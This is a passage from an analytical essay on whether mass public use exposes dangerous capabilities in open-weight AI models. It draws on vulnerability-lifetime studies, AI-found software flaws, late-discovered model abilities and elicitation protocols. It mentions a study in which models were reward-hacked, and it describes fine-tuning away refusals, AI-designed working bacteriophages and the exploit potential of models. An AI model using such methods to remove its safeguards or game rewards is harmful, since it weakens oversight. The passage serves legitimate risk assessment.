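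The calculation requires that ordinary inputs sometimes trigger the fault and that somebody notices the result. Heartbleed met neither condition, because normal software doesn't send the malformed request that exposed a server's memory, and a server that answered one kept running as usual. The expected number of reports from ordinary use was therefore close to zero with a million machines and would have stayed there with a billion.

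### How long flaws survive

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether a program becomes more secure with age. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and traced each reported vulnerability back to the release that introduced it. Their data covered 15 releases over seven and a half years. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these older flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that scrutiny was removing them. But the process was slow, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

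Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues made a much larger measurement in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). The date when any one flaw entered a program is hard to establish, so they used an automatic method that gives a good average over many flaws. In the open-source projects they studied, vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so with a mean of four years, about one flaw in 12 would last more than ten.

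Both studies could include only flaws that somebody had found, because an undiscovered flaw has no end date. The true lifetimes are therefore longer than the measured ones, and the studies can't show by how much. For example, in 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a feature to the code that handles internet connections and introduced a flaw that nobody found until 2026. The flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it could not appear in their data.

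### How often a second person finds the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the chance that someone finds a flaw another party already knows about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation measured it in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They obtained a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, and checked which of the flaws had since become public. The exploits and their flaws lasted 6.9 years on average after the first discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile like this one.

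Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found higher rates of duplicate discovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. Between 15% and 20% of the vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

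The two samples differ enough to explain much of the gap. The flaws in RAND's sample came from a group that wanted working exploits and kept them secret, so they were probably harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, some of whom paid for reports and so attracted many searchers. If the rates stayed constant, outsiders would find about 25% of the flaws in RAND's sample within five years, compared with 56% to 67% of those in Herr and colleagues' sample.

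These rates are the closest thing in software security to a measured value of q, the probability that the public would have exposed a capability by now if it existed. A year without a discovery lowers a 20% suspicion that a specific flaw exists to about 19% if q is 5.7%, and to about 17% if q is 20%. But if a program had 20 independent flaws, each with a 5.7% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one came to light within the year would be about 69%. A year without any discoveries is therefore stronger evidence against a program or model having many dangerous properties than against it having a particular one.

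### Paying people to look

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they report, which gives some users a reason to look for them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analyses the date and size of each reward paid by 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne up to February 2016.

Most programmes produced a burst of discoveries in the first weeks. After that, the weekly number fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme still makes about 40% as many discoveries in its hundredth week as in its tenth, so it slows down without approaching a clear end. Some programmes didn't follow this pattern. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and discoveries at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

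Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but the total rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers enrolled. They saw this as support for an earlier theory that each person brings a different mix of skills and assumptions, and so finds bugs that others would miss. Böhme and Falk found diminishing returns from adding fuzzing machines, but those machines all searched in the same way.

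This is the best quantitative support for Linus's law among these studies, but a programme with many easy bugs probably attracts more researchers, so the extra people may be partly a result of the bugs. The slowdown in reports may also reflect fewer searchers rather than fewer flaws, because researchers leave old programmes for new ones, where bugs take less work to find. Reports about an AI model could slow for the same reason once users move to newer models.

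### Does openness help attackers as much?

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a standard result in software reliability. If testers fix the many faults in a large program as they find them, the failure rate after testing for a time t is roughly K/t, where K is a constant.

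Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw L times harder to find for everyone. The testers' time t is then worth only t/L, so the program reaches its users with a failure rate of KL/t instead of K/t. But the attackers also work L times more slowly, so they find flaws at a rate of

(KL/t) / L = K/t

and L cancels out. If secrecy makes each flaw ten times harder to find, the testers leave more behind, and the attackers' slower progress exactly makes up for it. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, N/(eT), has the same property, since it contains no term for how difficult the faults are.

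Helping attackers and defenders equally doesn't give them equal chances. Anderson made this point in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) with an example like this. A program has a million flaws, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one flaw. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw.

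Anderson's symmetry is useful mainly for showing what has to differ before openness favours attackers or defenders. A company that keeps its source code secret still lets its own testers read it, so secrecy may slow attackers more than defenders. But a company that can hide flaws in its code also has less reason to fix them. Anderson's model also assumes that everyone promptly gets a fix once a flaw is discovered, which often doesn't happen.

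A flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, illustrates the last problem. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, FreeBSD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used code with a common ancestor. MIT fixed the flaw in its version in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed code in 2008 and kept it for 17.5 years. Throughout that time, anyone could have compared the two versions and used MIT's fix as a clue to the flaw.

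AI has made this kind of delay more dangerous. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, writes that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. Releasing a fix therefore helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it yet, and he thinks it has become more important for projects to release their patches at the same time.

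### A new kind of search in old code

Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 to search code that people had been examining for decades was an unusually direct test of many eyes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

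In OpenBSD, the model found the flaw from 1998, by then 27 years old, which would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video for browsers, phones and streaming services and is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. The line fails only when a single frame has far more sections than any real video contains, so those runs provided almost no evidence about how the line handles such frames.

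Successive models have found very different numbers of flaws in similar code. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files in the Firefox browser over two weeks, which led to 112 bug reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. HackerOne, which sells security services, says the industry had treated flaws as sparse only because its methods found them slowly.

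AI tools other than Mythos Preview have also found software flaws. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system discovered all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. The money and attention that OpenSSL received after Heartbleed, almost 12 years earlier, had not been enough to uncover them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview without using the most advanced models.

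Decades of human review may have removed the worst problems from OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The OpenBSD crash was the most serious flaw that Carlini and colleagues found there in 1,000 runs, and they thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. But FreeBSD had a comparable history of public scrutiny, and the model turned FreeBSD's 17-year-old flaw into an exploit that let an outsider take full control of a server without logging in.

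### Reported and confirmed findings

The headline totals from these searches include both a model's guesses and flaws that people have checked. The number of confirmed flaws can be much smaller than the total. Blanco cites an earlier search by the researchers behind CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, in which AI agents produced 759 crashes. After people examined them, nine confirmed zero-days remained.

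The largest totals in 2026 come from Anthropic and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they can repair their own software. Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself. Z.ai published a ledger of findings when it announced GLM-5.3 in August.

| Search | Reported | Confirmed or open to checking |
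|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, about 50 partners with Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | More than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity | Few public details; Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest example |
| Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 confirmed by outside security firms; 629 patched |
| Z.ai's ledger, at 18 August 2026 | 2,436 findings in 269 projects | 53 disclosed; 2,383 under embargo |

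The Glasswing total is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic withheld full details, saying they would put users at risk until people had installed the patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier called this refusal to release details "a big problem" and noted that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed.

Anthropic (2026) has paid six outside firms to check the findings of the open-source scan, and 94% of the 6,376 they have reviewed were real. That percentage may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones. "Real" also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The model's severity ratings are less reliable. By May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and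 agreed that 62% deserved such a rating.

A patch is stronger evidence, because it shows that a maintainer found something worth changing. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic reported to them, or about 12%. The share is low partly because the model finds flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. Blanco found that one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%. Another security company and laboratories at two Chinese universities had submitted 742 more. Blanco concluded that the total reflects a disclosure programme rather than a model's ability. In August, outsiders could examine only the 53 disclosed findings, about 2% of the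 total.

Some of the confirmed flaws would have been found without Mythos Preview. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and one in which AISLE had already found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix. The totals therefore overstate what Mythos Preview added. But even the 629 patched flaws, some of them decades old, are enough to change how we read the older record. They show that software with few reported flaws still had many left for a better method to find.

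### What the new finds say about the old evidence

Ozment and Schechter found that reports of old OpenBSD flaws became rarer. This could have meant that few flaws were left, or that existing methods had found most of the flaws they could find. The several dozen findings from 2026 favour the second explanation, although some may be minor or come from newer code.

Attacks are an even poorer guide to the number of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports data from VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck tracked 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, and 14 of them, or 1.3%, had confirmed attacks. The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same. Someone who judged this software by the attacks on it would have missed nearly 99% of its known flaws. The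 no-harm argument about open-weight models has the same weakness.

The old rediscovery rates may also be out of date. Lang, who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, reports in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that independent groups using language models are finding the same flaws before the first report becomes public. Bagnall estimates that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. According to the Linux kernel documentation, contributors should now treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds gave similar advice (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, 2026).

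The Samba figure allows a rough calculation with the Chao1 formula. Suppose Samba received valid reports of 60 different bugs, 40 reported once and 20 twice. The minimum number of bugs still unreported would be 40² / (2 × 20), or 40. The true number could be higher, because people who use the same models find the same bugs. It could be lower, because fixing a bug quickly leaves little time for a second report. At best, the formula estimates how many bugs today's models can find with today's prompts.

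Rediscovery thus depends on how similar the searchers' methods are as well as how many people are searching. When everyone has the same new tool, they quickly find the flaws it can detect, and a continued lack of new reports becomes fairly good evidence that few of those flaws are left. A better tool can make that evidence obsolete within weeks, as Mythos Preview did for Firefox.

### From source code to weights

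Some of this carries over to open-weight models. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that newcomers may find things that earlier users missed. If a popular model can do something dangerous with a common prompt and scaffold, many people will probably notice at about the same time, and at least one of them will probably report it.

But Mehta's audit of OpenSSL and the search that found the OpenBSD flaw depended on source code that a person or a model could read. A programmer can see that a line of code fails to check the length of a message and work out what an attacker could do before the failure happens. Nobody can read a model's weights this way and list what it can do. Researchers can study the activity inside a model, but to learn whether it can build an exploit, they usually have to make it try. An open-weight model is more like a compiled program whose source code is missing. Its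 users can run and alter it, but they can't inspect it the way Linus's law requires.

Users of ordinary software also share an interest in removing its flaws, because a flaw in OpenSSL endangers everyone who relies on it. A dangerous capability in a model endangers people other than the user, and some users want to keep it. The volunteers in Raymond's account took part because they wanted the program to work better, whereas some of the people who work hardest to get an exploit out of a model will be doing so because they want to use the exploit.

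The biggest difference between open-source software and open-weight models is what happens after someone finds a flaw. The failure rate in Anderson's model falls as K/t only because testers remove each flaw they find. When someone discovers a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, the developer can train it out of the next version, but every existing copy keeps it. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Defenders and attackers both learn what the model can do from more testing, but the testing doesn't reduce what attackers can do with it.

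Defenders can still use the discovery to protect the targets. If a model can find flaws in a browser, the browser's developers can run the same model and fix what it finds, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. How well this works depends on how quickly the target can change. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the patch. Protecting people against a new pathogen would take far longer.

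## Abilities that went unnoticed in models already in public hands

AI models have a much shorter history than open-source software, but researchers have already found abilities in popular models that months of public use had not revealed. Most of these abilities are harmless, such as solving competition mathematics. They still help in judging the argument from public use, because anyone who had found them earlier would have had no reason to keep quiet.

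### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020. The model seemed poor at problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic. Within weeks, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that its characters got more sums right when asked to explain their working. The players posted examples on forums, but the effect went largely unmeasured for a year and a half.

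In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised the score of the company's PaLM model on a set of school word problems from about 18% to 57% by putting eight worked solutions in the prompt. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, with no examples, raised a GPT-3 model's score on an arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%.

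Kojima's team used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained since 2020, so the original may have gained less from this trick. GPT-3's weights were also closed, but people needed only a text box to use the trick. Ordinary users found it quickly, yet most people who relied on published scores in 2021 would still have underestimated the model, because few people hear about or believe a forum post about a game.

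### Three late discoveries in Qwen2.5

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models with open weights in September 2024, and they became popular with researchers. Over the next 13 months, three teams greatly improved the models' mathematics scores using methods that seemed too minor to work.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning across 50 subjects. To build this set, they collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They chose the 1,000 after discarding badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. That would cost roughly $20 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, although preparing the data cost more.

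The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. It solved 15, while the original model solved 8 (26.7%). When the fine-tuned model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers could add the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself. With this method, it solved 17 (56.7%). Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers were correct, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working more than new mathematics.

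In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally a program rewards correct answers. When the researchers instead rewarded each answer at random, with a probability of one half, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong ones raised it by 24.1.

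Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any improvement must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's existing habit of writing out its reasoning as Python code, which it couldn't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training of any kind raised the habit's frequency from 65% to 90% or more. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

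In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that one prompt unrelated to the task, which anyone with a copy of the model could have typed, improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how software draws an answer from the model's probabilities, leaving the weights and prompt the same. They raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which strongly favours the likely ones. Nobody can list every answer, so their program approximates this by writing a draft, picking a random point, and rewriting everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable it is under the model.

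A standard setting called low temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one word at a time. Suppose a model starts with method A 40% of the time, always continuing in the same way, and with method B 60% of the time, splitting equally between two continuations. Low temperature with the same exponent chooses B about 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Karan and Du's method compares complete answers. A scores 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the two versions of B together score 2 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0162, so their method chooses A about 61% of the time. This helps when a likely first step leads to many mediocre answers.

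| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct rewards | 78.5% |

The method needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature, which users could do long before October 2025, gave more than three quarters of the same gain. The method therefore added about 6 points, rather than 25, to what a sensible user would have got.

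There are other reasons not to exaggerate how hidden these abilities were. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it also released a post-trained version that was already good at such problems. The later discoveries showed how little was needed to bring the base model to that level. The base model had also probably seen some of the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute over random rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

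*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 on freshly generated arithmetic and found that only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random and incorrect rewards also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model was trained. These rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models as well. Shao and colleagues say in a revised abstract of February 2026 that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled, partly because others have since found gains outside the Qwen family. The random-reward result is good evidence that a benchmark score can understate what a model will do after a small change, but weak evidence of a hidden ability to solve new problems.

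### Does training reveal an ability or add one?

If post-training only makes a model do more often what it could already do, public use of the original weights had at least some chance of exposing the ability, but it could not have exposed an ability that post-training added.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities the base model already has. They gave models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

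If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its success rate to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. The average score with one attempt rises from 1% to about 25%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to 2.5%.

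To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in an easier set. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one answer. They did find that a model could gain new abilities by distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output. Gemini wrote the reasoning in s1's training examples, so the training may have added some of s1's reasoning ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) nevertheless takes the small number of examples as evidence that the ability was already in the weights.

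Chen, Zheng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that pass@k at high k is biased against trained models. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 but can crowd out other solutions. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

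Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained. When they trained only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. They conclude that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve.

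This doesn't settle the matter, because by the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 256 failures. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in all 256. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) would count an ability as new only if the base model could not produce it with any number of attempts. That definition is clear but hard to use, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of words some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues make a similar point and rely on realistic numbers of attempts.

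Later studies have reached different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reported better results after a change in the training prompts, even when the model was given many attempts. But it classed 96.7% of the 239 correct answers it checked as "reward-hacked", meaning the model got the rewarded answer without properly doing the work.

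*Primitives and Paths* (2026) is the most useful paper on this dispute because it examines how the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only when the model already produced occasional complete solutions. Knowing each step separately was not enough. But training the model to combine steps could get it to produce occasional complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then greatly improved its success rate.

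A model may have learned every step of an exploit but never complete one in public use until someone trains it to combine the steps. If it already succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker may not need to train it, because a program can check each attempt on a test machine. Whether the ability was there all along makes no difference to attackers, who care about how hard it is to get. The same reasoning applies to successive models such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because people with the older weights may be able to reproduce whatever part of the improvement came from post-training.

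### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested whether much cheaper models could recognise them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight models, six of them open-weight, the FreeBSD function that contained one of the flaws, along with some background about the function. The models had no tools and could not run code. All eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

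The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. In one attempt, gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole publicly described chain of errors, and the open-weight Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had already done the searching, and compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that Fort asked the models to describe an attack, not to build and test one. Fort acknowledges both limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argues that good scaffolds divide a large program into small pieces anyway, so a cheap model can examine every one. His company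 sells such a system, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the full transcripts are public.

A follow-up test weakened his case. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran each model three times on each version. Among the six models with complete results, all 18 runs on the flawed code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. At those rates, a warning multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a flagged function still has only about a 0.15% chance of having one. gpt-oss-120b got all six of its runs right, but most of the other models would have produced too many false alarms for a human reviewer to handle. Repaired code is an unusually hard test, though, because it looks so much like the flawed version.

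OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after testing how dangerous it could become if fine-tuned for harmful tasks. People could therefore download a model able to explain the OpenBSD flaw about eight months before anyone publicly showed that it could. Nobody could have run this exact test earlier, because the flaw was unknown, but anyone could have given the model the same OpenBSD code. The tests show that models millions of people already had could do part of Mythos Preview's work, though not that small models could have replaced it.

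### Working viruses from the Evo models

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced its open-weight DNA model Evo in a preprint of 27 February 2024. Its successor, Evo 2, followed in February 2025. Both could write long, realistic-looking stretches of DNA, but Arc Institute's *Evo* noted that the sequences still needed laboratory testing. McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages* points out that the genomes in the original Evo 2 paper existed only on a computer.

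In September 2025, the developers and their colleagues reported in a preprint that the models could design complete, working viruses. The work was later published in *Science* as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people, and the team used a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host. The team fine-tuned the models on related viruses, filtered thousands of designs by computer and made the best ones in the laboratory. Of the 285 designs tested, 16 (about 6%) worked (Arc Institute, *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes*, 2025). A mixture of the working viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

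The published models failed when the researchers prompted them for sequences resembling the natural virus, but the fine-tuned versions succeeded. The result also depended on the team's filters and laboratory skill. The developers had long aimed to design a whole genome, so they were not surprised by an ability that others had missed. Proving it took 19 months from the release of Evo and seven from the release of Evo 2. Someone without a laboratory could have generated a working genome in the first week but would have had no way of knowing that it worked.

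The Arc Institute says Evo can't generate human viral sequences because its developers left human viruses out of the training data. That assurance covers the published model but not modified versions, such as an early one fine-tuned on proteins from human viruses. Nobody has shown that this version produced anything dangerous. Brian Hie, who led the phage work, still defends open release. In Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he accepts that bad actors could use modified versions but argues that natural pathogens pose the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce.

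### Abilities that users found quickly

Users often do find abilities quickly. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023, and within about a day the programmer Grant Slatton found that it could play chess at the level of a good club player if the prompt gave the moves in standard notation. OpenAI's chat models, by contrast, often made illegal moves. Three days after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Jonas Degrave showed that it could imitate a computer's command line, including files and programs that didn't exist.

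Both of those models were closed. Open weights also let people quickly make discoveries that require further training. Meta released its first Llama models to researchers in February 2023. Within three weeks, a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest one to follow instructions like a chatbot.

In the chess and command-line cases, the method fitted in a prompt and the user could judge the result at once. We expect public use to uncover abilities best under those conditions. The odd prompt that improved Qwen's mathematics was just as easy to type, but it took months to appear. Nobody had a reason to try it, and noticing the improvement took hundreds of test problems.

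### How long the discoveries took

The table counts from the month in which outsiders could first use the model to the first public demonstration.

| Model and release | Discovery | Lag | Method | Size of effect | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (closed), June 2020 | Noticed July 2020; measured from January 2022 | 1 month; 19 months | Asking for reasoning in steps | 17.7% to 78.7% on an arithmetic test, in a later version | Game players, then researchers |
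| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and longer thinking | 26.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 | Researchers |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 months | Training with random rewards | 21.4 points on MATH-500, partly from memorised problems | Researchers |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months | A different way of sampling | 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH-500 | Researchers |
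| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months | Showing it the flawed code | Explained the OpenBSD flaw in one attempt | A security company |
| Evo, February 2024; Evo 2, February 2025 | September 2025 | 19 months; 7 months | Fine-tuning, filtering and laboratory tests | 16 of 285 virus designs worked | The developers and colleagues |

We can't use these lags to estimate how often a released model has an undiscovered ability, or how long a typical one stays hidden. The table includes only abilities that somebody has found, and we chose these cases because they were found late. The table would look the same if people had found 114 other abilities in the first week, which would make these six 5% of the total. It would also look the same if 600 more were still undiscovered, which would make these six 1% of all the abilities that went unnoticed at first.

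The lags are also biased short, because they leave out abilities that people haven't found yet. Suppose a model released two years ago had 100 unnoticed abilities, and people will find them at a steady pace over ten years. They would have found 20 so far, with an average lag of one year, but the average for all 100 would be five years. No lag for gpt-oss can be longer than 16 months yet. The column showing who made each discovery is biased toward researchers, because ordinary users mostly don't publish papers.

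However, a few cases are enough to refute a general rule, and anyone who claims that six months of mass use will expose any important ability in an open-weight model has to explain the lags of seven months or more. Qwen2.5 was among the most heavily studied open-weight families, the abilities were legal and easy to score, and the finders were eager to publish. The reporting probability was therefore close to one, and almost all of the delay was the time it took someone to try the right method. For a browser exploit, any reluctance to report it would add to this delay.

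## What deliberate testing finds that public use does not

Targeted elicitation is meant to shorten the wait until someone tries the right method. Testers choose one task and try to get a model's best performance on it through prompting, scaffolds or fine-tuning. They make far fewer attempts than the public does, but nearly all are competent, and the testers know how many they made and how each one ended.

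### The procedure

The aim, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is to uncover the full range of what people could use a model to achieve. A thorough search for a dangerous capability has six steps:

1. Choose the task and the success threshold, as in the V8 claim in the first section.
2. Start from a version of the model that does not refuse.
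3. Add the tools and scaffold that a capable attacker would build.
4. Spend heavily on long and repeated attempts.
5. Fine-tune the model on material from the domain.
6. Stop according to a rule written down in advance.

Removing refusals matters most when the questions are openly about causing harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored about zero because it always refused. After further training, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. On hacking exercises, the released version never refused, so removing refusals added nothing.

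How much tools help also depends on the task. In the same study, a web browser contributed much of the improvement in biology but hardly helped with hacking. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its hacking attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

The best recent figures on how inference compute affects test results come from the AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from the larger token budgets on five of the seven benchmarks.

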